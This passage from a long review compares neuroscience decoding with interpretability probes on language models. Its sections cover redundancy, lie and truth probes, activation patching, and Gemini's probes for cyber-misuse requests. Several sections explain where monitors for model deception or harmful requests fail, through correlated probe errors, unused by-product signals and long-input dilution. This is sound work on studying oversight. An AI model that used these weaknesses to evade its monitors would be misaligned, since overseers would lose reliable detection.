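The estimate of tens of thousands is extrapolated from a few hundred neurons, and Moosavi and colleagues dispute this kind of inference. They analysed recordings from five mice viewing stationary stripes tilted between 43 and 47 degrees, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons recorded in the same area of each mouse. For groups of neurons of different sizes, they measured the strength of each independent pattern of noise and how much of the signal lay along it. The strongest patterns grew in proportion to the number of neurons and overlapped with the signal,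 as they must for information to reach a limit. But enough of the signal lay along weaker patterns for information to keep growing. In one mouse, information grew roughly as $N^{0.52}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons would about double it. They found no limit in any of the five mice.

They also explain how earlier studies could have found a limit that wasn't there. $I_0$ in the formula may grow in many different ways, so a curve with a limit can fit finite data very well even if the information has no limit. One earlier method, which keeps only a few dimensions of the activity, made information appear to level off in simulated data where it grew without bound.

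The dispute remains open. Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate, from power laws fitted to the recorded neurons, and they deliberately omit from their theory the limit on how much information the retina can supply. *Strong information-limiting correlations in early visual areas*, by Montijn, Liu and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion. But both sides find heavy redundancy. Even if information grows as $N^{0.52}$, ten times as many neurons give only about 3.3 times as much information, whereas neurons with independent errors would give ten times as much.

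### Six readings from one retina

One should be able to divide a redundant population into several groups that each carry enough information to decode the signal. Marre, Botella-Soler and colleagues (2015), in *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population*, did this with ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. They placed salamander and guinea pig retinas on an array of 252 electrodes and showed them a dark bar that moved at random. A linear decoder reconstructed the bar's path from the cells' impulses. With 140 guinea pig cells, the correlation between the decoded and true paths was 0.95, and the typical error was about 5 micrometres.

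The researchers ranked 123 cells in a salamander retina by their usefulness, using a penalty that pushes most cells' weights to zero. They added cells from the top of the ranking until the decoder reached a correlation of 0.85, about 90% of the whole population's performance. Then they set those cells aside and started again with the rest. They found six groups, with no cells in common, that each reached 0.85. Later groups needed more cells because the best ones were already in earlier groups.

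A second measurement gave a similar number. The researchers estimated how much information each cell carried about the path on its own, and the sum of these estimates was 6.4 times the information the 123 cells carried together. In the guinea pig, the ratio was 6.6. In groups of fewer than ten cells, the information carried together was close to the sum, so redundancy appeared only in larger groups.

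Each of the six groups can track the bar, but they probably share part of their error, so they don't provide six independent measurements. If their errors had been independent, the average of the six reconstructions would have had a correlation of about 0.97 with the bar's true path. The decoder for the whole population reached only 0.93. Some shared error is hard to avoid because all the cells receive their signals from the same sheet of photoreceptors.

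### Copies inside artificial networks

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, found similar redundancy in BERT, an older language model that analyses text instead of generating it. They trained linear probes to tell human writing from the output of six text generators. The probes read 9,216 units, 768 from each of BERT's 12 layers, at a special token that stands for the whole text. Accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 98.8%, depending on the generator.

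A sparse probe, which gives most units a weight of zero, then picked out the most useful 53 to 92 units. Blicharz and Grunwald overwrote those units with their average values and ran the original probe again without refitting it. Accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. Overwriting the same number of random units lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

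The chosen units were nevertheless informative. New probes using only the 45 to 62 most consistently chosen units were right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time. When the researchers copied the selected units' values from a machine-written text into the activations of a human one, the original probe's output changed to "machine" in 1% to 8% of cases, at least ten times as often as with random units. So a few dozen units are enough to detect most machine-written text, but the original probe hardly depends on them because the other 9,000 or so carry the same information.

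These edits changed only the numbers that the probe received. Blicharz and Grunwald did not rerun BERT with the altered units, so the result does not show what BERT does with the signal. Some of the redundancy probably comes from BERT's design. BERT, too, has a residual stream, so a probe that reads all 12 layers receives much of the same content many times. These copies are inherited, so an error in an early one will tend to appear in later ones.

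In a single-author preprint, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, independent researcher Shu (2026) split the units of one layer into four non-overlapping blocks in each of two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Shu chose the blocks in advance, without regard to which units were useful, and tested each one for a representation of whether two people in the text had the same attribute. In every block, a direction fitted with one form of question and one set of names ranked the cases perfectly for 256 new pairs of names and a different form of question. The ranking compared cases only within each pair of names, which is easier than finding one threshold that works for all pairs.

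Shu also examined what later computation does with such copies. In a classifier of pet photographs, some units in the last layer raise the score of the predicted breed and others lower it. Shu changed either the background or the animal and compared the effects of the two groups, $U_1$ and $U_2$, using the ratio

$$R = \frac{(U_1+U_2)^2}{U_1^2+U_2^2}$$

Effects of 3 and 2 add up to 5 and give a ratio of 1.9, while effects of 3 and −2 mostly cancel and give 0.08. Over 444 images, the ratio averaged 1.09 for changes to the animal and 0.91 for changes to the background. The cancellation for background changes was mild on average and occurred in 266 images. Both groups of units can carry information about the background while their effects on the answer partly offset each other.

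In Qwen2.5, even the direction of the effect depended on the prompt. Shu added the same change to the activations in two versions of a prompt, with "red" and "blue" as the possible answers in both. This shifted the difference between the two words' scores by an average of +0.0065 in one version and −0.0018 in the other. The effects are tiny and were measured on 52 pairs of names, and in Llama the pattern also depended on the answer words. Still, the number of blocks from which a probe can read a factor evidently does not determine how the factor affects the output.

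### What the copies protect against

Redundancy protects a probe against loss or noise in some of its units, as in the BERT experiment. It can also help a signal survive further processing. *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* compares populations that hold the same amount of information and pass it through a linear step to a second layer with its own noise. It proves that the most information gets through when the first population's only noise is the kind that mimics the signal. Such a population holds many copies of one imperfect estimate, so the second layer's noise largely averages out across them.

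Copies at different tokens can also help. *Latent Undertow* (2026) studies typos, which are common in messages to chatbots. A typo sharply changes the activation at its own token, which can mislead a probe that reads only that token. The disturbance fades within a few tokens, so a probe that reads slightly later is not misled.

But if the model has misunderstood the text, the later tokens and the other units will probably all reflect the misunderstanding. In the cipher example, a developer could delete half the units without changing the probe's wrong output. Similarly, the many directions along which Boxo and colleagues could detect deceptive arguments protect against a disturbance in any one of them, but they would not help with an argument that the model had failed to recognise as deceptive.

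### Two probes on the same activations

A developer might hope to catch more lies by running two probes and raising an alarm if either one flags an answer. How much this helps depends on whether the probes miss the same lies. If each misses a share $p$ of them, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two probes each miss 5% of lies and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of lies get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, about 4% do. The table also shows the share of true answers that at least one probe flags, assuming each flags 2% and their false alarms have the same correlation as their misses.

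| Correlation between errors | Lies that both probes miss | True answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 4.05% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second probe catches fewer than one in five of the lies that the first one missed. A single upstream error can produce a correlation this high. Suppose an error in the model's processing makes every probe miss the same 4% of lies, and each probe independently misses about 1% of the others. Two probes then both miss 4.01% of all lies, and ten probes still all miss 4%. This 4% floor plays the same role as $\varepsilon$ in the information formula.

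Two probes can have very different weights and still make the same mistakes. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues note that when shared noise limits a population, many different sets of weights extract essentially the same information. Evidence from the retina suggests that splitting the units between the probes does not solve the problem either. Probes trained on the same examples may also have learned the same misleading cue, which correlates their errors even if the model represents the text correctly. A developer can estimate the correlation by counting how many lies the second probe catches among those the first one misses, but the result holds only for the kinds of lies in the test set.

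The theory of Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also covers signals from two brain areas. Noise that enters one area alone limits what a decoder can read from that area, but the other area can help correct it. Noise that enters before the two pathways separate affects both areas. If the two areas give equally precise estimates with independent errors, averaging them halves the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only 10%.

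A second monitor is therefore more useful if it draws on a different source of evidence from the first. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a language model will be sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The highest AUROC came from combining activations with features from outside them. One set of nine such features had an AUROC of 0.70 by itself, compared with 0.75 for one of the activation probes, so adding a weaker source to a stronger one can still help if their errors differ. However, the combined monitor's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for a simpler monitor based on the model's output uncertainty.

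## Information a network carries and information it uses

A probe may be able to detect lies from several separate groups of units even if the model uses none of them to decide what to write. Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem, since the brain may not use a signal that they can decode from it. They have tried to find out whether it does by comparing a decoder's errors with the animal's, and by silencing the neurons that carry the signal. Researchers can now run stricter versions of these tests on artificial networks.

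### The decoder's dictum

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if a decoder can read information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because it carries that information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) similarly hold that neural activity represents information only if it conveys the information to later brain regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

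Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for the dictum in five steps:

1. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart from the activity, the activity contains information about them.
2. If the brain represents something in a population code, there must be some way to decode it, since the brain has to do so itself.
3. A state represents what it carries information about, provided that the information is in a format the rest of the system can use.
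4. A linear decoder resembles the brain's own way of reading its signals, because a neuron also combines its inputs in something like a weighted sum. Whatever a linear decoder can read is therefore in a usable format.
5. So successful linear decoding is good evidence of representation.

Ritchie and colleagues object to the fourth step. Neuroscientists already reject the argument when the decoder is nonlinear, because nonlinear decoders are powerful enough to extract almost any feature from a brain area. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders have a similar problem, since they use any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can pick up. The brain could compute such a sum, but that does not mean it computes the one the decoder found.

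Much of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue. In the primary visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns that are too narrow for these blocks to resolve. Decoders can still identify the tilt of a striped pattern from these measurements, and researchers disagree about why. The decoder may rely on slight unevenness in how the blocks sample the columns, a bias in the brain's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the pattern.

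The middle temporal area (MT) specialises in motion, and most of its cells respond to direction, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. Yet in one fMRI experiment, decoders identified motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from MT, so someone relying on decoder accuracy would have picked the wrong area as the motion specialist. Decoders can also miss information that is present. In some face-processing areas of the monkey brain, single neurons strongly represent whose face it is, but a decoder could not read this from fMRI.

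The coarseness of fMRI is not a problem in a language model, but the greed of linear decoders is.

Ritchie and colleagues consider the reply that no scientist really believes the dictum, but they find it in several influential papers, including one that defines information as explicitly represented if it can be read from a linear combination of neurons. They also consider the reply that the dictum holds for the areas with the best decoding, but the motion example contradicts this.

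The third reply is that a signal must be in use if it predicts behaviour. In an experiment by Williams, Dang and Kanwisher, people judged the shapes of objects, and decoders could read shape category from two parts of the visual system. Decoding from the lateral occipital complex worked only when people answered correctly, while decoding from the other area worked whether or not they were right. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital complex guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as some evidence of use, but point out that an area can carry unused information that correlates with what the brain does use.

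They would give more weight to a match between the structure of the activity and the structure of behaviour. For example, people respond faster to images that evoke brain activity further from a linear decoder's threshold, as a standard psychological model of decisions predicts. Such a detailed match is less likely to arise by accident. But it is still a correlation, and an unused copy of the signal the brain uses could produce it too.

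### Criteria for a dedicated mechanism

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for a representation under four headings: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. A neural response $r$ is sensitive to a feature $s$ if one can infer $s$ from $r$. They measure this as

$$\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

where $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about $s$, and $I(s;r)$ is the amount by which knowing $r$ reduces it. If half of a model's answers are lies, $H(s)$ is 1 bit. A probe that is right about 90% of the lies and 90% of the true answers removes 0.53 bits, so the sensitivity of the activations to lying is at least 0.53.

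Specificity is the share of the variation in $r$ that $s$ explains. It is close to zero for a language model's whole activation, which varies with everything in the text. Invariance means $r$ does not respond to other features when $s$ stays the same. Functionality means later processes use the information.

Pohl and colleagues illustrate these ideas with an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and the unripe ones green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Using a variety that can be green when ripe would reveal the mistake. But even a signal that tracks ripeness may have no function. Activity could spill over from the area that assesses ripeness into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision to eat the apple.

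A probe and well-chosen inputs can provide evidence on the first three headings, but functionality is a matter of cause and effect. To show that a network has a dedicated mechanism for a variable, a researcher should establish that:

- some components compute the variable, including for kinds of input that the researcher did not use to find them;
- changing the signal for the variable changes behaviour in a way that the researcher predicted in advance;
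- equally large changes to other units or directions do not have the same effect.

The second criterion is demanding for a lie probe. Suppose a researcher takes a model that is about to lie and sets the signal to the value it has during honest answers. If the model uses the signal to lie, it should now give the true answer. A different wrong answer, or a garbled one, would show only that the change disturbed the model.

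### Silencing parts of the brain

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) was long a leading candidate for where monkeys make certain decisions. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, many LIP neurons gradually change their firing as the evidence builds up, and a decoder can predict the monkey's coming choice from their activity. But in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug and found no measurable effect on the monkeys' performance. Silencing area MT, which supplies evidence about motion, made performance much worse.

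Later experiments did find an effect of silencing LIP. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. This clearly biased their choices, but the bias faded within each session, and more gradually across sessions, although the neurons were still silent. The researchers concluded that other areas had compensated.

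The same happens in MT, which is undoubtedly involved in judging motion. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence, but only transiently* (2018), Fetsch, Odean and colleagues used light to suppress small groups of MT neurons that preferred similar directions. This changed the monkeys' choices and their confidence, but the effect weakened over each session and was small whenever the dots were visible for more than about a third of a second.

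The lack of an effect from silencing LIP shows that the monkeys could decide without it, which is enough to establish that LIP isn't necessary. But if the effect of silencing fades even in MT, an intact brain may still use LIP. Finding out what LIP normally does requires measuring the effect of silencing early, before other neurons take over.

### Information linked to choices

*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception by Combining Statistics, Intervention, and Behavior* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proposes counting only the sensory information in neural activity that also informs the animal's choice. Suppose a monkey has to report which way dots are drifting, and they drift right on 100 trials. The monkey wrongly chooses left on 20 trials, and a decoder reading the monkey's neurons also gets 20 wrong. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect them to coincide on about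 four trials. If they coincide on 16, the decoder tends to be wrong when the monkey is, as we would expect if the monkey relies on these neurons.

This measure can overestimate the information the network uses if attention lapses, as can the earlier comparisons of correct and error trials. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend combining the measure with interventions.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave language models a list of paired words followed by distracting text, then asked for the partner of one of the words. At the end of training, Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly on 272 of 400 trials with six pairs. A probe on its activations picked out the right word on 225 of those 272 trials. This could mean that the model had the answer but didn't use it.

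Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample to this kind of reasoning. Suppose a model scores two answers, A and B, and chooses the one with the higher score. A's score is always 0, and B's is −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model always chooses A, even when B is correct, but information about which answer is correct still reaches the output and changes B's score. Researchers should therefore examine a model's scores as well as its answers, because decoded information can affect the scores without affecting the choices.

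In a separate test of Pythia-1.4B, the right word had the second-highest score in 12 of 232 errors early in training and in 43 of 193 at the end. The test also compared a decoder fitted to the model's final activation with one fitted to its scores for the candidate words. On the errors from the end of training, the decoder that read the activation had no clear advantage, so the test gave no evidence that the model's last step, from activation to scores, had discarded the answer.

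### Features that a truth probe shares with the model

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the information a truth probe decodes also affects the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, such as statements about which country a city is in, and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe, a direction in the residual stream at layer 20, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

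They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activation into 16,384 features, each with its own direction. They ranked the features first by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, and then by how much a small change in each feature shifted the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

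The researchers then removed groups of features and let the model finish its computation. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers when there were 16 of them and 27% when there were 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The gap was smaller in a stricter test that ranked the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing those that mattered only to the probe changed 8.5%.

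The next table compares groups of 16 features chosen in different ways, with results averaged over five runs.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Most sensitive output | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

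The first group did best because Tiwari and colleagues chose its features by both how active they were and how closely they aligned with the probe. A feature can align closely with a probe but rarely be active. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses, and combining them with activations gives a much better one.

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction has some influence. The other 82% stayed the same, even though the removal made the probe useless at that layer. Those answers may have had margins too wide for the removal to change them, or the model may have carried the same information in other directions.

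The changes also fail the second criterion for a lying mechanism. Removing the features changed the answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. If the features had carried an intention to deceive, removing them should have made the answers more accurate. They seem instead to just add support for answering "True". These results are for one model at one layer.

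### Causes that a probe reads poorly

A probe can also miss information that a network uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Another token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from CLS.

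Researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another and lets the computation continue. One image contained objects A and B, and the other only A. In the middle layers, they copied the activation for A from the run on the first image into the run on the second. The network's count changed from one to two, even though A was present in both images. The activation for A evidently carried something about the total count, although probes could read the count only poorly from such tokens.

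In the final layers, probes could read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching these tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token, so anything copied into the CLS token can be overwritten. By the final layers, this transfer has finished and the model no longer uses the object tokens. The patterns held across 20 pairs of images, although in images with three or four objects, patching often changed the count without restoring the right number.

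In a language model, the last layer's output at a token affects only the prediction at that token, because later tokens draw on activations computed before that output. If a probe finds information in the output that the prediction doesn't depend on, the model cannot use it anywhere else.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for information that can control a language model even though decoders can't read it. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without any examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models, and compared steering with these vectors to decoding with the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation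 and checks whether the right word is among the ten most likely.

In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked but the logit lens didn't recover the answer at any layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, adding the capital-city vector at layer 4 produced accuracy as high as 88%, while the logit lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6%. The opposite pattern, with a readable answer but no successful vector, occurred in only three combinations.

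This is weaker evidence of hidden information than it may seem. The vector specifies which task to do, whereas the logit lens is used to look for the answer, which later layers may still have to compute. Steering was also scored more leniently, because an output counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the few words generated, while the logit lens was scored only on the next token.

A small neural network trained as a probe could decode the answer in five of the ten cases, including the capitals in Llama. Three of the other five concern the colours of objects, where the test had little power because a list of ten common colours covers nearly every answer. In those three cases, a probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well as one trained on the true labels.

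Steering also does not show whether a model uses the same direction without intervention. Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector that pointed from Pythia-1.4B's wrong answer towards the word their probe had decoded. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random vector of the same length. But the added vector was half as long as the activation, and a vector that large may activate later components that the model's own, weaker signal does not.

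### A circuit for subject and verb

The clearest positive cases involve grammar. Arora and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which requires "are", and "The parent", which requires "is". In harder pairs, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They estimated each neuron's effect on the choice of verb from 300 training pairs for each of four sentence types, then tested the highest-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs.

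Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct form of the verb minus its score for the wrong one. Faithfulness measures how much of this gap survives when only the circuit works normally:

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

Here "circuit only" means the researchers fix every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation, and "none" means they fix every neuron in the model this way. Completeness is the same ratio when they fix only the neurons in the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the gap is 4 in the intact model, 0 with all neurons fixed, 3.8 with only the neurons outside the circuit fixed, and 0.2 with only the circuit fixed. Then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

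Arora and colleagues found that about 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. The circuit meets the criteria for a mechanism well, because the researchers predicted the effect of changing it and much larger changes to the other neurons had little effect on the verb. The low completeness also means that no other neurons held a backup copy the model could use.

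The count of 100 depends on using neurons as units. Circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP's output had to be about 100 times larger. These coordinates are arbitrary in the same way as those of the residual stream, so the larger count comes from describing the same mechanism differently. The circuit also omits whatever attention contributes, and short sentences from fixed templates are an easy case.

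### When removing one copy changes nothing

Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 when the subject is plural, and a later neuron computes

$$\min(1,\; n_1 + n_2 + n_3)$$

Removing any one or two of the three leaves the result at 1, while removing all three reduces it to 0. A researcher who removes them one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them matters, although the later neuron reads all three.

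In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a real case that works much like this. They used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six neurons in six layers makes words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an".

The researchers measured the effect of removing neurons with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's old and new probabilities for the next word, which is 0 if nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 and changed the probability of the model's original top prediction by an average of 0.42. Removing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. When they kept the six neurons and four others that are active in most contexts, and removed all the other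 MLP neurons in those six layers (about 86,000), the median divergence was 0.053.

They then tested every subset of the six neurons on 100 prompts, keeping the four general neurons and leaving the others in those layers removed.

| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest and its best partner | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
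| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron could perform most of the group's function when it was the only one left, with a divergence of 0.68. Yet removing it had little effect, because the other neurons could compensate. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. But in a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

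In these examples, the copies are already active before the removal. A network may also compensate after a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed an attention layer from a language model, a later layer often changed its output in a way that made up for part of the loss. This is called self-repair. It happens because later components receive a different residual stream, and it involves no learning, since the model's weights stay fixed.

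Before the final output step, a language model rescales the stream to a standard size. Removing one contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that this accounts for some of the recovery, together with small sets of neurons that respond to the removal.

A researcher can measure self-repair by comparing the effect of removing a component when all later components are held at their original outputs with the effect when they can react. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score of the right word. If removing it lowers the score by 3 with the later components held fixed, but only by 1 when they can react, the later components have made up for 2 points. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to freeze the rest of the brain, so they had to infer compensation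 in LIP and MT from effects that faded.

### Separating use from damage

Removing more units at once deals with redundancy, but if a researcher removes half a layer and the model stops lying, it may have lost the ability to do anything complicated. A larger removal also doesn't always have a larger effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more of their shared features, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because the last ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

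| Result | Possible alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the signal changes nothing | Other units carry copies | Remove the whole group, and test whether it is sufficient alone |
| Removing the signal changes nothing | Later components compensate | Hold the later components fixed |
| Removing the signal changes nothing | The model uses it in another layer or at another token | Repeat the removal elsewhere |
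| Removing the signal changes behaviour | The model is damaged in general | Remove something equally large, and test unrelated tasks |
| Adding the signal changes behaviour | The push creates an unnatural state | Copy the signal from a real run |

The choice of an equally large removal matters because two directions can have the same length while the activations vary much more along one of them, so removing that one takes more out of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, controlled for this in models trained on both images and text. They found a direction that separated the two kinds of input, removed it while the models worked on text alone, and compared the effect on tasks that involve imagining a space with the effect on tasks that only require manipulating symbols.

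In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy on following navigation instructions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on evaluating logical expressions by 5.6 points. In a test over several layers, none of 101 random directions produced as large a difference between the two tasks. Other directions chosen to remove as much of the activation produced an average difference of −1.9 points, compared with 15.2 for the real direction. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered accuracy on the navigation task by only 2 points.

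Zhang and colleagues also studied two models that have separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them. Removing a direction from the generation pathway mainly harmed spatial reasoning. Probes could also read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing directions there made the models worse at both spatial and non-spatial tasks. The information in that pathway overlaps with what the models need for general reasoning, so this experiment doesn't show whether they also use it to reason about space.

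## Monitors for harmful requests and when a by-product signal is enough

Whether a model uses a signal matters to anyone who wants to explain the model. A developer who only wants to stop people from writing malware with a chatbot may not need to know. One could argue as follows:

1. A monitor only has to predict which requests are harmful.
2. A by-product signal can predict this.
3. So a by-product signal is good enough for a monitor.

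Decoders in brain-machine interfaces can predict a movement from cells that do not cause it, which seems to support the argument, but its second step is weak. Accuracy on held-out examples shows only that a signal predicted harm for requests like those in the test, in the version of the model tested. A monitor also has to work on new kinds of requests and after the developer updates the model. A by-product signal depends on a correlation between harm and something else the model processes, and the model's computation may do nothing to preserve that correlation.

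### Properties of the text and states of the model

This matters less if the developer would notice the predictions getting worse. A person can tell whether a request asks for malware by reading it, so a developer can label a fresh sample of requests every month, count the monitor's mistakes and retrain it. Checking a deception probe is harder, because whether a model believes what it writes is a state of the model, and the text may look the same either way.

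Because the text determines the activations, a probe for a property of the text cannot use any information that the text lacks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, puts this as

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the property, $O$ is everything the model has read, and $A$ is the activation. The probe's advantage over a text classifier is that the model has already done most of the work, which makes the probe very cheap to run.

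Some of what makes a request harmful may also be missing from the text. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) distinguishes the text of a request from the user's intent and from the context, such as whether the user has permission. A security team and a criminal could ask for help with the same malicious program in the same words, and neither a person nor a probe could tell the requests apart without more information.

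### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations at one middle layer while it processes the user's input. The task is difficult because many harmless requests look similar. For example, a student may ask how a famous breach happened, or a programmer may ask for code to be checked for weaknesses.

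A linear probe gives every token a score, and the researchers compared several ways of combining these into one overall score. The simplest is to average them. An attention probe takes a weighted average whose weights depend on the activations, so it can learn which tokens matter. A third design, MultiMax, computes several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score across all tokens, and adds these up. For further tests, the researchers selected a design that takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. All but the simplest designs first pass the activations through a small neural network.

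Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs, then tested on inputs of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding requests with computer code. Three Gemini models instructed to judge the requests were also tested. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
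| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax with 20 scores per token | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.14 |
| Selected probe, highest window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

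The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long input because the harmless tokens far outnumbered the harmful ones. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and harmless tokens each score −1. The average is 5 for the request alone but −0.999 if it sits among 900,000 harmless tokens. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, described the same weakness.

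Taking the highest score solves this problem, but it gives longer inputs more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, an input of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and an input of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Averaging over short windows reduces these false alarms because a single odd token is no longer enough to trigger one.

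The averaging probe stopped predicting on long inputs although the signal was still there. The selected probe read the same layer and was also trained only on short inputs, yet it caught 97% of the long attacks. Training on long inputs also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

The weighted error combines results from nine test sets. An error rate on ordinary requests counts ten times as much as the same rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as much as the same rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. By this measure, the selected probe did better than Flash Lite and somewhat worse than Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it was much worse than Flash at detecting some kinds of attack. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of one set of disguised requests, compared with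 21% for Flash.

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes' predictions with labels on several kinds of new input, found where the probes failed, and changed the design. They did not need to investigate whether Gemini has a mechanism for recognising cyberattacks, and they didn't do so. Their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

### Rare harm and a second check

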